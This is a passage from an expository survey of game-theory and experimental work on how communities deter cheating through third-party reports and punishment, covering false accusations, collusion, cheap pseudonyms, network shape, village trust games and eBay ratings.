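In the protocols of Vilaça and Rodrigues, both partners can be tempted to cheat, yet Ben has no reason to hide Ana's offence. Ana is punished but otherwise continues to trade, pass on reports and punish others. If Ben cheats Carla, he faces the same punishments as if Ana had never cheated him. Carla also expects the same from him whether or not he tells her about Ana, so he can't get more out of her by keeping the offence secret.

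An agent also cannot improve its own treatment by what it says. Others ignore its statements about itself, and its statements about third parties affect only how others treat those third parties. When messages have a fixed size, leaving out a report does not make them shorter. An agent therefore neither gains nor loses by reporting honestly.

This is enough for an equilibrium, but it is fragile in practice. If writing a report took Ben a moment's effort, or if he feared revenge, as an eBay user might fear a bad rating in return, he would do better to keep quiet. Ali and Miller say that their market model also leaves out retribution and the effort of communicating. A small reward for reporting would make up for the effort and risk, but would also give agents a reason to report offences that never happened.

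### Invented accusations

In the three-person scheme where Ana works for free to redeem herself, her free work is worth about 294 to Ben, so he would have a strong motive to make up an offence if he could. Ali and Miller avoid this problem by assuming that nobody can fabricate evidence. Even their scheme with random clocks needs evidence at one point, because only an offender's first victim spreads the news. Without proof, an offender could invent an earlier victim to keep the real one quiet.

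A penance, by contrast, benefits nobody, so Carla gains nothing by accusing Ana falsely. A spiteful agent or a competitor might still do so. In the earlier example with five agents, Ana would lose about 10.3 from one false accusation in place of the true one, and she could not refute it.

Signatures stop agents from forging each other's reports, but Ben can still sign a false report of his own. Ali and Miller mention a different kind of signature from Joyee Deb's work, in which anonymous players identify themselves through messages. Players can still impersonate each other in Deb's scheme, so it punishes the offender's whole community.

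Another approach is to compare what several players report. Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, studies players whose payoffs depend on their own and their neighbours' actions. Each player sees only their own payoff, so they can tell that some neighbour deviated but may not know which. Players can send messages to anyone without reducing their payoffs, either privately or to a group whose members can all verify who else received the message.

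Laclau proves a folk theorem for networks in which any two players differ in at least one neighbour, not counting each other, and shows that it fails on all other networks. Suppose Ben suspects that either Ana or Carla defected, and Dev is a neighbour of Ana but not of Carla. Dev's payoff also changed if Ana defected, but not if Carla did, so Ben can identify the defector from Dev's report. A ring of five players meets the condition, but a ring of four does not, because opposite players have the same two neighbours. A network in which everyone is linked to everyone else also fails, because every deviation affects all the other players and nobody can clear a suspect.

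Dev might lie, so the strategies also require offenders to confess. If at most one player deviates at a time, then when Dev lies, the original offender tells the truth. The hardest case is a player with only one neighbour, since nobody else can check that neighbour's accusation. Laclau's solution is to punish both players, which makes a false accusation unprofitable. It also punishes an honest accuser, but keeping quiet wouldn't help the accuser, because the offender is then expected to confess.

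### Checking a message by another route

Benso's folk theorem for fixed networks, which requires the network to stay connected without any one player, has to work with less communication. Players see their neighbours' actions directly, but they can send messages only to neighbours. The equilibrium has four phases:

1. **Cooperation:** everyone plays the agreed actions.
2. **Communication:** after a deviation, its witnesses spread the offender's name and the round in which it happened.
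3. **Punishment:** the others hold the offender to the lowest payoff they can force on it.
4. **Reward:** those who carried out the punishment receive a bonus, since punishing may have been costly.

Benso points out that the bonus creates a motive for false accusations. An agent could accuse an innocent neighbour, help punish them and collect the bonus.

The protocol blocks false accusations by attaching a fresh random number to every message, which only the sender's neighbours see. Suppose Ana, in a ring of ten, tells her neighbours, Ben and Jo, that Jo has deviated. Jo knows this is false and sends Ana's number to Ben the other way round the ring. Ben sees that it matches the number on Ana's message and rejects the accusation. If Jo had not detected a lie, the number sent round would not have matched.

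Ben believes an accusation only if Ana repeats it in nine rounds out of a block of 17 and no matching number arrives by the ninth. Jo's warning has to cross eight links, so it can reach Ben in time. Ana can't rely on anyone else to block the warning, because Benso assumes that at most one player deviates in each round, and Ana is that player whenever she lies. A true accusation gets through for a similar reason, although it can take many rounds to reach everyone.

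These models differ mainly in what they let agents do with messages:

| Model | Who can receive a message | What a dishonest sender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and Miller, three or more partners | The current partner | Hide past meetings, but not invent them |
| Lippert and Spagnolo, 2004 version | Neighbours who still cooperate | Withhold evidence, but not invent it |
| Ali and Miller, markets | Trading partners, and others on the same side of the market | Say anything |
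| Laclau | Anyone, privately or on a verifiable list | Say anything |
| Benso | Neighbours | Say anything, but others can cross-check it |
| Vilaça and Rodrigues | Current partners | Gain nothing by lying about others, and convince nobody about itself |

Cross-checking is much harder on a changing network. Jo's warning reaches Ben because the ring is still there in the next round and everyone knows its shape. When links form and break, an honest warning may take longer to arrive than the accusation.

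### Agents who cheat together

All these equilibria protect against agents who deviate on their own, but Vilaça and Rodrigues left collusion as an open problem in 2016, and their penance protocol is vulnerable to it. When Carla meets Ana in round 3, Carla demands a penance that lowers Ana's payoff by 6 and is worth nothing to Carla. Both would be better off if Carla dropped the demand in return for a favour worth, say, 1. No one else sees the meeting, so no one would punish Carla for this. If Dev takes the same bribe in round 5, Ana's discounted loss falls from about 10.3 to 1.7. That is still more than the 1 she saved by cheating Ben, but smaller bribes would make cheating profitable. Garbage messages have the same weakness, since sending real content is no more of a burden to the punisher than sending garbage and is worth β to the offender.

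Victims can also collude with offenders. In Ali and Miller's model, Ana has cheated Ben, but both want to hide this from Carla because each hopes to cheat her later. Even if Carla could question them at the same time, each would admit the truth only if the other did.

Benso's paper, published nine years after Vilaça and Rodrigues's, still lists coalitions as an open question. Benso conjectures that a similar protocol could handle k deviators per round if the network stayed connected after the removal of any 2k − 1 players. For two deviators, each player would need at least four neighbours, and a group of ten could handle at most four deviators even if every player were linked to every other. The conjecture covers players who deviate separately in the same round. For coalitions that plan together, theorists would first have to decide which groups can form and whether their members share what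 they know. One definition Benso considers allows only certain coalitions, such as a player's neighbours, and requires that none of them can deviate in a way that benefits all its members.

### Returning under a new name

An accusation is useful only while others can connect it with the offender. On many online services, Ana can cheat Ben, leave, and return under a new name. If new names are free, no punishment can make her worse off than a newcomer, so newcomers have to be given worse terms than established members to deter cheating. Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyse this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* and describe the worse terms as making newcomers pay their dues.

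The dues must be large enough to deter cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.95, suppose partners defect against a newcomer for its first k rounds, so the newcomer earns 0 instead of 1 in each. An agent that cheats and returns under a new name in the next round gains g and loses δ + δ² + … + δᵏ. Deterring this takes two rounds of dues when g = 1 and six when g = 5.

Dues fall on every honest newcomer, whereas nobody has to carry out the threat of ostracism if everyone behaves. With six rounds of dues, a newcomer loses about 5.3, or roughly a quarter of the 20 an established member can expect to earn. Its partners also lose because they forgo cooperation with it. In Friedman and Resnick's model, no equilibrium avoids most of this loss as long as players can change names freely.

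Charging for names replaces the dues with an entry fee, which deters people from changing names but may keep out those with little money. Friedman and Resnick also suggest that a trusted intermediary could give each person one permanent name for a particular activity without revealing who they are. Newcomers would then not have to prove themselves, since nobody could start again under a new name.

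If people can freely create new names, the other two attacks also become easier. One person with several names can sign the same false accusation several times or act as a coalition. Benso's limit of one deviator per round would then be of little use, because the players who cross-check each other might all be the same person.

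## What changes when the network is fixed, predictable or chosen by the agents?

A protocol for a network that changes unpredictably has to allow for the worst sequence of meetings that agents think possible. Most economists who study networks work on an easier problem, in which links either last for the whole game or change with probabilities that everyone knows. A few models let agents choose their partners, which helps punishers in some ways and offenders in others.

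### Tight groups

When links last, Ben will always meet Ana again, so he can deter some cheating on his own. The extra deterrence from third parties depends on the shape of the network. In *Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies*, Ali and Miller (2013) compare networks that all players know. Each linked pair meets at random times and decides how much to put at stake. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier three-person example, with stakes φ in place of effort. Anyone who has shirked, or met a shirker, then shirks towards everyone, so news of shirking spreads without players telling each other.

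If each pair can again expect ten more meetings, the limits are still 10 for an isolated pair and 13.2 for a triangle, where Ana may meet Carla before Ben does and profit a second time. Ali and Miller call the discounted probability of such a second chance "viscosity". If Ana has d partners and v is the discounted number she can expect to exploit after Ben, she works as long as

(φ + φ²)(1 + v) ≤ φ + 10dφ.

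In a ring, shirking has to spread around the rest of the ring to reach Ana's other neighbour, which gives Ana more time. The table shows the results of applying their formulas to several networks.

| Network | Partners per person | Further partners Ana can expect to exploit (discounted) | Highest stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated pair | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Ring of 12 | 2 | 0.91 | 10.0 |
| Ring of 6 | 2 | 0.86 | 10.3 |
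| Ring of 4 | 2 | 0.70 | 11.3 |
| Triangle | 2 | 0.48 | 13.2 |
| 4 people, all linked | 3 | 0.80 | 16.2 |
| 10 people, all linked | 9 | 1.80 | 31.5 |

Twelve people with two partners each therefore do better as four separate triangles than as one ring, where third parties add almost nothing. Ali and Miller generalise this. If nobody can have more than d partners, the best network consists of separate groups of d + 1 people who all deal with each other, because Ben can then reach each of Ana's other partners directly. The 2013 draft leaves one step of the proof unfinished, but the figures for rings and triangles do not depend on it. *Trust in Cohesive Communities* (Balmaceda and Escobar, 2013) also finds that fully connected communities are best, in a model where trading opportunities arise from outside. Members of such communities share more knowledge of what has happened, which helps them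 coordinate punishments.

The limit depends on the random timing. If all pairs met at the same moment, Ana could shirk on Ben and Carla together, and the limit would fall to 10. It would also be 10 if Ben and Carla had no link, because Ben then couldn't affect Ana's dealings with Carla.

Ben is willing to spread the shirking, which was hard to guarantee in Kandori's contagion. The partners raise the stakes until Ana is exactly indifferent between shirking and cooperating. Ben has already lost Ana as a cooperative partner, so he has less to protect than she had and prefers to shirk on Carla. Adjustable stakes serve the same purpose here as random amnesties in Ellison's model.

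Very patient partners who always meet again can sustain high stakes without third parties. On a changing network, patience cannot replace third parties if Ana never meets Ben again. The triangle would also fail the worst-case test, because meeting times are random and Ben could take arbitrarily long to reach Carla.

### People whom others can talk about

In *Whom can you trust?*, King (2019) asks which members of a network others can trust. People first trade with a random partner. Messages about cheats then travel along a fixed communication network, where each link passes a message on with a given probability. Finally, everyone meets a new random partner, and those who have heard that their partner is a cheat refuse to trade. Cheats block messages about themselves, so King removes the cheat from the network before working out who can hear about the cheating.

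Take eight people in a star, with one at the centre and a one-half chance that a message crosses each link. In King's numerical example, cheating gains 0.15 and a later refusal costs 0.5. With δ = 0.95, the threat works if the cheat's next partner has at least a 32 per cent chance of knowing, provided that incorrigible cheats are rare. Counting only the shortest routes gives these chances:

| Who cheats whom | Chance that the cheat's next partner knows |
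|---|---|
| The centre cheats an outer member | 14% |
| An outer member cheats the centre | 57% |
| An outer member cheats another | 39% |

When the centre cheats, the victim can't warn anyone, so the only danger is that the two will meet again. Cooperation requires both partners to be trustworthy, and nobody therefore cooperates with the centre, even though everyone can see it. The outer members can cooperate with each other, and they owe this to the centre, which carries their messages. (King also counts longer routes, which raise the last two figures.)

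In a line of eight people, the two in the middle hear the most news, but the two halves of the line can't exchange news about them. Warnings from the two at the ends spread poorly, so partners risk little by cheating them. The people between the middle and the ends can cooperate with the most partners.

King's rule for removing the cheat is the same as the rule that a punishment opportunity can't depend on a path through the defector. It also shows why short cycles help. If any two of Ana's neighbours know each other or share another neighbour, news that would have gone through Ana can go round her in the same number of steps or fewer. If the shortest way round is one step longer, the news may not arrive before the next trade.

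Benso's condition, that the network stay connected without any one member, also appears in older theory. Nava's survey describes a folk theorem by Renault and Tomala for players who don't discount the future and see only what their neighbours do. The theorem, which concerns Nash equilibria, holds if and only if the network meets this condition.

When links appear and disappear, a cycle in the network is not enough, because the meetings also have to happen in the right order. King's model avoids this problem because the same links carry messages throughout the time between the two trades.

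### When everyone nearby sees the same thing

Wolitzky (2012), in *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, finds that people in the middle cooperate more, not less. His players contribute to something that benefits others, such as a village school, and each player's neighbours see the contribution. If a player ever shirks, those who see it stop contributing, and so do those who see them. On a fixed network, the most that player i will contribute is

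xᵢ = Σ δ^d(i,j) · f(xⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other players, d(i,j) is the number of links between i and j, and f(xⱼ) is what i gains from j's contribution. The further away j is, the later j reacts, and the less that reaction deters.

For five players in a line, with δ = 0.5 and f(x) = √x, the players at the ends contribute up to 1.22, their neighbours up to 1.70 and the middle player up to 1.86. News that the middle player shirked reaches everybody within two rounds, while news from one end takes four rounds to reach the other.

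Wolitzky's model differs from King's line in what an offender can hide. His middle player makes one contribution that both sides see, so both learn of any shirking at once. In pairwise exchange, Ana can cheat someone on her left while behaving perfectly towards those on her right, and her central position then protects her. The message exchange of Vilaça and Rodrigues is closer to King's case because its links are private.

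Adding a link to Wolitzky's network never lowers anyone's maximum contribution, but which player has the highest maximum can depend on how patient the players are. In one of his examples, a seventh player connects two triangles by linking to one corner of each. The two corner players each have three neighbours, while the middle player has only two but is within two steps of everyone. The corner players have the highest maximum when the discount factor δ is 0.4 (1.849 against 1.839 for the middle player). The middle player has the highest at δ = 0.5 (3.475 against 3.425), because more patient players give more weight to reactions from two steps away.

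### Not knowing the rest of the network

Players in these models know the whole network. In *Efficiency in Repeated Two-Action Games with Local Monitoring*, Nava and Piccione (2011) instead assume that players know only their own neighbours and must treat them all alike. They show how punishments can still die out without anyone coordinating them, with each pair of neighbours keeping its own count.

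Suppose player 1 in a ring of six defects once, in round 1. Players 2 and 6 defect in response in round 2. Their defections also hit players 3 and 5, who retaliate in round 3, and player 4 retaliates against both of them in round 4. All the counts are then back at zero, and everyone cooperates in round 5, after each player has defected exactly once. In a ring of five, the two chains of retaliation meet when players 3 and 4 defect against each other in round 3. Simultaneous defections cancel out, so cooperation resumes in round 4, and in neither case do the players need to know how long the ring is.

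Equilibria of this kind don't depend on players' exact beliefs about the network. But the network, though unknown, stays fixed once play begins. Player 3 can punish player 2 in round 3 because they are still neighbours. If their link had vanished after round 2, player 3 would have had to drop the punishment or punish someone else, who would have mistaken it for a new defection.

### What known odds are worth

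Wolitzky's model also covers networks that change. In each round, nature draws a new network from a distribution that everyone knows, independently of earlier draws. If all players are equally well observed and value each other's contributions equally, a single number determines how well this way of observing each other supports contributions. Wolitzky calls it "effective contagiousness":

Σ δᵗ · E[number of players who know of a deviation after t rounds].

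Only the average spread of news matters for deterrence. Suppose that in each round everyone sees everyone else with probability one tenth, and otherwise nobody sees anything. At δ = 0.95, an agent who stops contributing for good then expects to lose 69 per cent as much as if everyone always saw everything. If the probability is one in a hundred, the expected loss is still 17 per cent as much. No deterrence can be guaranteed for every possible sequence of networks, because in one of them nobody ever sees anything.

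Variation around the average number of people who learn of an offence in each round can affect cooperation indirectly. Wolitzky shows that, under fairly broad conditions, a group cooperates more when this number is likely to be moderate than when it is likely to be either very high or very low. A few early witnesses can all pass the news on, whereas a round in which nobody hears of the offence delays its later spread.

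In Wolitzky's model, players learn who saw them only after they have acted. This timing matters because if Ana knew in advance that nobody would see her in a given round, she would contribute nothing in that round. In Vilaça and Rodrigues's model, agents know their current neighbours before they send anything, and the oblivious-adversary test treats a tempted agent as if she also knew all her later meetings.

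Players may also know the odds but not the network itself. King notes that Itay Fainmesser's models of buyers and sellers differ from King's own because the network is not common knowledge. In both authors' models, people can trade with partners with whom they exchange no information.

A seller's uncertainty about which of her buyers talk to each other can protect them. Suppose she has ten regular buyers and loses 1 for each one who leaves. If she cheats one of them, each of the other nine has a 30 per cent chance of hearing about it and leaving too. On average she loses 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, which deters cheating for any gain below 3.7. If the odds were unknown, a designer who wanted a guarantee could count only on the cheated buyer leaving, which deters gains below 1. The other 2.7 depends on the seller not knowing who talks to whom. Once she finds a buyer who talks to nobody, she profits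 from cheating that buyer whenever the gain exceeds 1.

### Choosing partners who will keep each other honest

If a link between Ben and Carla helps to keep Ana honest, people have a reason to care about who else their partners know. Ali and Miller note that a link that completes a cycle also benefits people other than the two who form it. If an extra link costs no more than the average link so far, the best network links everyone to everyone. If links become more expensive as a person adds them, groups of moderate size do well. In an earlier version of *Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies*, Miller and Ali let agents form the links themselves and found that the best network is attainable in equilibrium. It consists of many separate groups if everyone is alike. If some matches are better than others, it resembles real social networks more closely, with short distances between people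 and many mutual acquaintances.

Miller and Tan study newcomers who join a growing network. A newcomer first meets strangers, then friends of those it has linked with. Any link with a friend of a friend completes a triangle, and both partners can then work harder because a third person can help to punish shirking. With the same costs and meeting rate as in the earlier examples, if a link outside a triangle is worth 100 to a newcomer, a link in a triangle is worth about 131. A new link that also brings an existing one into a triangle for the first time is worth about 163.

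Miller and Tan call a link "supported" if the two partners have a friend in common. If newcomers form twice as many links with strangers as with friends of friends, about 60 per cent of links are supported in a large network where each newcomer meets many people. The share rises to at least 77 per cent if newcomers also go back and form links specifically to support their existing ones. But they have no reason to connect all their friends to each other, since one common friend is enough to support a link. Such networks have many supported links without being made up of closed groups, which is closer to what surveys of real networks find than Ali and Miller's ideal is.

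After Ana cheats Ben, the neighbours who eventually punish her are those Ben's news can reach through her other neighbours, without passing through her. They need to know only their own neighbours and the links among them.

Miller and Tan argue that new arrivals don't make cheating worthwhile for Ana, even though they assume that everyone they meet is innocent. She would have received the same new links if she were innocent, they argue, and each arrival can only add to the people who may punish her. Their 2021 draft only sketches the proof. The argument also relies on links being permanent. If links could break, a common friend might be gone by the time Ben needed one.

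### Avoiding the people who know

People who can choose their links may use that choice to avoid being watched. Wolitzky considers players who can cut links before play starts. Nobody gains by cutting a link if players benefit only from their neighbours' contributions, but some players do gain if everyone benefits from every contribution.

With δ = 0.5 and the same square-root benefits as before, three players who all see each other each contribute 1 and get a payoff of 1 per round. If two players cut the link between them, each takes longer to react to the other's shirking, so each of the two has to contribute only about 0.65. Their payoffs rise to 1.05, while the third player's falls to 0.81.

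Avoidance after an offence is more damaging. In the penance protocol example, Ana performs a penance of 6 for Carla and another for Dev, because refusing would lose her the trade. Suppose she could replace each of them with an equally good partner who hasn't heard about her offence. She will switch if doing so loses her less than 6. If each switch loses her less than about 0.58, her total loss is smaller than the 1 she saved by cheating Ben, and the protocol no longer deters her.

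Her choices have then removed two punishment opportunities. Vilaça and Rodrigues exclude this by fixing all meetings before play begins. If she can choose her partners, she may meet none of a network's many potential punishers after she cheats. She doesn't need to know exactly who has heard about the defection, because she can avoid everyone who might have met Ben.

When agents choose their partners, they can also punish a defector by refusing to deal with her, which requires no penances or garbage messages. In King's model this refusal is credible because people who hear of an offence believe the offender will always cheat, so they avoid her to protect themselves. Refusal is harder to sustain when both sides would still profit from the trade, because Carla would have to give up a good exchange or find another partner.

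Refusal hurts Ana more when more people know about her defection. Suppose that each approach to a possible partner lowers her payoff by 0.1, and that she can keep trying within a round until someone accepts. If half the population has heard and refuses, she needs two approaches on average instead of one. At δ = 0.95, she loses 1.9 over the rest of the game from the extra approaches, which is enough to deter a defection that gains her 1. If only a tenth have heard, she loses about 0.2. Defecting stops being worthwhile once a little over a third of the population knows, so news has to spread widely, not just reach the few people she would have met next.

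There is less theory on this case than on fixed networks or random pairing. Wolitzky's 2022 survey describes models with more flexible, non-random matching as "relatively understudied".

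## What do experiments, villages and markets show?

Later punishment deters Ana only if news of her defection would reach people she will deal with, those people would act on it, and she expects this and so doesn't defect. Few studies observe all of these steps. In many laboratory experiments, for instance, the computer delivers the news, so nobody has to pass it on.

### Outsiders who pay to punish

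In 2004 the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published experiments with students in Zurich that tested whether uninvolved people will punish. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player had 10 points and could keep them or give them to a partner, who received triple the amount. Keeping the points, or defecting, therefore left a player 10 points better off whatever the partner did. An outsider could then spend points to punish a player, who lost 3 points for each point spent. Everyone was anonymous and there were no later rounds in which punishing might benefit the outsider, so a selfish outsider would have kept the points.

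Many outsiders paid anyway. The table comes from a version with 94 players, which compared outsiders with the defector's own partner.

| Who could punish the defector | Share who did | Defector's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The defector's partner | 67% | 25.2 points |
| An outsider, if the partner had cooperated | 59% | 9.3 points |
| An outsider, if the partner had defected too | 33% | 4.3 points |

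Outsiders occasionally punished cooperators too, lowering a cooperator's payoff by about 1.8 points on average. A defector who had exploited a cooperator and faced one outsider therefore still earned about 2.5 points more than by cooperating. A second outsider who punished as heavily would have made defecting unprofitable, but people may leave the punishing to someone else when they know another person can do it.

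Outsiders punished someone who had defected against a cooperator much more than someone who had defected against another defector. People evidently draw this distinction when they can see what both sides did, but they couldn't draw it from a record that lists only an agent's own actions.

In a related experiment, one player divided 100 points with another who had none, while an outsider watched. About 60 per cent of outsiders punished players who gave less than half. A player who gave nothing lost 42 points to punishment on average, which left 58, more than the 50 from an even split. The threat of punishment seems to have changed little, since players gave 24.5 points on average and people typically give about 20 per cent in similar experiments without an outsider.

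The punishers in the theory act out of self-interest, and many of the protocols are complicated because they have to make punishing worthwhile. Fehr and Fischbacher's results suggest that people need less incentive to punish than the theory assumes. But their experiments measured willingness to punish a stranger immediately, with full knowledge of what had happened.

### Cutting ties instead of retaliating

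People can also punish by refusing to deal with a defector. Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*, had 384 students in Singapore play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of 12, for at least 25 rounds. Everyone began linked to everyone else. In each round the computer picked some pairs at random and let them change their link. Either partner could cut a link, but both had to agree to a new one. Each player then chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours, meaning the players they were linked to, or to defect against all of them. Players could see each neighbour's last five actions.

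Retaliating in this game also harms every innocent neighbour and leaves a defection on the punisher's own record. Cutting a link avoids both problems. Unlinked players get zero from each other, which is worse than mutual cooperation but better than mutual defection. According to Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, this kind of exit lets simple records of actions support cooperation.

Gallo and colleagues varied how often players could change links. In half of the groups, there was also a 15 per cent chance that the computer would reverse a player's intended action. Neighbours saw only the resulting action.

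| Network | Chance that a given pair can change its link in a round | Average wait for a chance | Pairs in mutual cooperation, no errors | Pairs in mutual cooperation, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 9% | 11 rounds | 25.5% | 14.4% |
| Fast | 50% | 2 rounds | 28.5% | 19.8% |

The last two columns give the share of all 66 possible pairs, linked or not, in which both players intended to cooperate. Errors reduced cooperation substantially in both networks. Faster change had a small effect, which could be chance (p = 0.35 without errors and 0.07 with them). Earlier experiments by Rand and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues had found that frequent changes strongly benefited cooperation, but Gallo and colleagues could not reproduce this. In another experiment, Shirado and colleagues found the most cooperation when links changed at an intermediate speed. When links changed too often,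 defectors reconnected to cooperators faster than cooperators could drop them.

Players retaliated less in the fast network, where they could soon cut a link, than in the slow one, though the evidence for this is weaker in the groups without errors. The estimates imply that, without errors, the odds that a cooperating player would switch to defection rose by about 59 per cent in the slow network and 44 per cent in the fast one for each additional tenth of the player's neighbours who had defected. With errors, the odds rose by about 37 and 22 per cent respectively.

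When players could cut a link to a neighbour who had cooperated in at least four of the last five rounds, they did so only about 2 per cent of the time. They offered new links to people with such records in about 90 per cent of cases, compared with less than 58 per cent for people with worse records.

In the fast network, errors made players less likely to cut links with apparent defectors and more likely to offer them new ones. The effect was not statistically significant in the slow network, where a player who wrongly gave a defector the benefit of the doubt could stay linked to them for a long time. Without errors, people who cooperated in the first round tended to end up linked to each other in the fast network, but this clustering disappeared when errors were introduced.

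When errors were possible, players could pass off a deliberate defection as an accident, and some took advantage of this. Among players with good records, the share who chose to defect rose from 16 to 30 per cent in the fast network and from 14 to 33 per cent in the slow one. Defections cannot be disguised this way in Vilaça and Rodrigues's model.

### Passing on the news

The computer supplied the records in that experiment, but in a 2014 experiment by Feinberg and colleagues, any warnings came from the players. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) describes the design and repeats the experiment with AI agents instead of people. Four players each received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and split it equally, so each point contributed returned only half a point to the contributor. After each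 round, players could send an anonymous note about one group member to that member's next group. In one version, after reading their notes, players could vote to exclude someone from the coming round.

The notes helped people cooperate and limited defection. Writing one earned the sender nothing, so the experiment is relevant to the weak point in Vilaça and Rodrigues's protocols, where agents neither gain nor lose by reporting honestly. People seem to report bad behaviour without a reward, at least when reporting is easy and anonymous and the offender cannot retaliate.

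Language models can do something similar. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), Zhu and colleagues (2026) let self-interested language-model agents gossip in ordinary language while playing repeated donation games, in which one agent can give something up to help another. The gossip could sustain cooperation when agents read each other's messages before acting. But these agents had already learned from human writing, so *The Reciprocity Gradient* asks whether agents can discover cooperation based on reputation purely by learning from their payoffs.

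Kimbrough and Rubin (2015), in *Sustaining Group Reputation*, ran a trust game in which players met random partners and knew only which group each partner belonged to. When group members shared information about their dealings, a group's early behaviour had a lasting effect on the gains from later exchanges, which were larger after good behaviour and smaller after bad. When members could punish others in their own group, the threat alone was enough to discourage bad behaviour. This is direct evidence of deterrence, but the punishers had a stake in the matter, since cheating damaged the whole group's reputation.

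### Who makes a good punisher in a village?

*Network Centrality and Informal Institutions* (Breza, Chandrasekhar and Larreguy, 2015) studied people who would go on living together, whereas laboratory players usually never see each other again. In 40 villages in Karnataka, in southern India, 930 people played 1,888 games face to face with others from their own village. A sender and a receiver each got 60 rupees. The sender could pass money to the receiver, the experimenters tripled it, and the receiver decided how much to give back. Players earned about 110 rupees on average, roughly three-quarters of a day's farm wage.

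The game had three versions. In the first, the two played alone. In the second, another villager watched but could do nothing during the game. In the third, the observer could also fine the receiver, who lost 4 rupees for every rupee the observer spent. Any effect of observation alone must come from what people expect to happen after the game, such as gossip or a refused favour. The difference between the second and third versions measures what the power to fine adds.

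On average, neither kind of third party changed how much senders passed on, but the effect varied greatly with who the third party was. Breza and colleagues had maps of the villages' social networks, and counted people as central if they had many contacts who were themselves well connected. An observer at the 75th percentile of centrality raised the sender's transfer by 9 per cent of the average, compared with one at the 25th. The power to fine added another 12 per cent.

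If the analysis leaves out characteristics such as caste, wealth and education, the estimate for observers becomes too noisy to distinguish from zero, while the estimate for fines hardly changes. The village data therefore support visible, immediate punishment more firmly than later, informal punishment. The experimenters also could not assign centrality, so central people may have differed in ways that the survey missed. Being a local leader or belonging to a higher caste did not make anyone a better third party.

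Giving the least central villagers the power to fine lowered transfers by almost 5 rupees, from an overall average of 28, possibly because fines crowd out goodwill without being a serious threat. Breza and colleagues also suggest that these villagers may be too afraid of revenge to fine anyone.

A central punisher helped most when the two partners were not close to each other. In such pairs, a central punisher raised transfers by about 9 per cent of the average, to roughly the level that close pairs reached alone, while a peripheral one lowered them by about 12 per cent. Close pairs did worse with a punisher than without. This fits the theory that third parties matter most where the two partners cannot discipline each other. It is also compatible with King's finding that nobody should trust the person at the centre of a star, because King studied whether central people would be tempted to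 cheat, while the village experiment tested how well they keep others honest.

The games did not track gossip, but a later experiment by Breza and Chandrasekhar came closer to doing so. They helped 1,300 villagers open savings accounts and set a six-month savings goal, and gave some of them a monitor from the village who received regular reports on their progress. Having a monitor raised savings by 35 per cent on average, and the increase was larger when the monitor was more central in the village's social network. Sixty-three per cent of the monitors said they had told others about the saver. More than a year later, other villagers were more likely to know whether a saver had beaten the goal if the monitor was central. News spread, lasted and changed behaviour in this experiment, but it was news about people's savings, not about whether they had cheated anyone.

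### Friendships as collateral

*Trust and Social Collateral* (Karlan, Mobius and colleagues, 2009) describes how third parties make loans possible by vouching for the borrower. Suppose Ana wants to borrow Ben's car and no court would help him get it back. Their friendship is worth 2 to each of them. If the car is worth more than 2, Ana would do better to keep it and lose the friendship, so Ben lends her only things worth up to 2.

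Now suppose Ana and Ben have a mutual friend, Carla, whose friendship with Ana is worth 3 and with Ben 4. Carla promises to pay Ben 3 if Ana keeps the car, and Ana promises to pay Carla 3 in that case. Ana would gain nothing by refusing to pay, because she would lose a friendship worth 3. Carla would rather pay Ben 3 than lose a friendship worth 4. Ben can therefore safely lend up to 2 + 3 = 5. If Carla's friendship with Ben were worth only 1, he could rely on her to pay at most 1, and the limit would be 2 + 1 = 3.

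A chain of friends can therefore secure only as much as its weakest friendship is worth, and separate chains add up. Suppose Ana and Ben are not friends but have two friends in common, Carla (worth 3 to Ana and 4 to Ben) and Dev (worth 2 and 1). The most they can secure is 3 + 1 = 4. In a larger network, the limit is what computer scientists call the maximum flow, which is the most water that could run from Ana to Ben if every friendship were a pipe with capacity equal to the friendship's value.

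The model leaves out how news spreads, because it assumes everyone sees whether Ana returns the car. Karlan and colleagues surveyed 299 households in two poor communities in Lima in 2005 to test whether valuable connections to third parties make people more trustworthy, or at least more trusted. Respondents named the people they spent most time with and those who had lent them money in the past year. They reported 254 loans, averaging about 23 dollars, and 46 per cent of households had borrowed in this way.

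The researchers took time spent together as a measure of a friendship's value. They then compared each borrower's friends by the strength of the direct link and of the links through common friends:

| Lender's direct and indirect links to the borrower | Share of loans |
|---|---|
| Both below the borrower's average | 14.5% |
| One above and one below | 21% and 22.5% |
| Both above | 42% |

These are shares of loans, so they partly reflect how many friends fell into each group. The statistical estimates are stronger evidence. Adding a link from the top third for time spent together made a loan 2.7 times as likely, and indirect links mattered about as much as direct ones. The weakest link in each chain determined its effect. This counts against two rival explanations, that people lend out of affection or because they hear more about the borrower's affairs, since the weakest link has no special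 role in either. Karlan and colleagues still could not rule these out completely. The data show whom people borrowed from but not what happened to those who failed to repay.

A later experiment looked directly at repayment by borrowers in Peruvian shantytowns. They needed someone to cosign their loans, and the interest rate depended on whom they chose. J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials on poverty, reports in its summary, *Valuing Trust in Shantytowns in Peru*, that having a friend instead of a stranger as cosigner was worth about 3 per cent in monthly interest. Karlan, Mobius and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Trust in Peruvian Shantytowns*, report that releasing the cosigner from responsibility reduced repayment if the cosigner was a direct friend, and had no effect otherwise. Some borrowers evidently repaid because a default would have hurt a friend. They may have feared losing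 the friend or cared about them.

### Ratings that invite revenge

On eBay, reports reach every later partner almost at once, so the difficulty is getting honest reports. Buyers and sellers originally rated each other, and a seller could answer a bad rating with another. Some buyers therefore kept quiet after a poor deal, and ratings looked better than the service was. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

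The change left sellers less protected against bad buyers. But eBay buyers normally pay first, so their reports matter most, as in Ali and Miller's market model.

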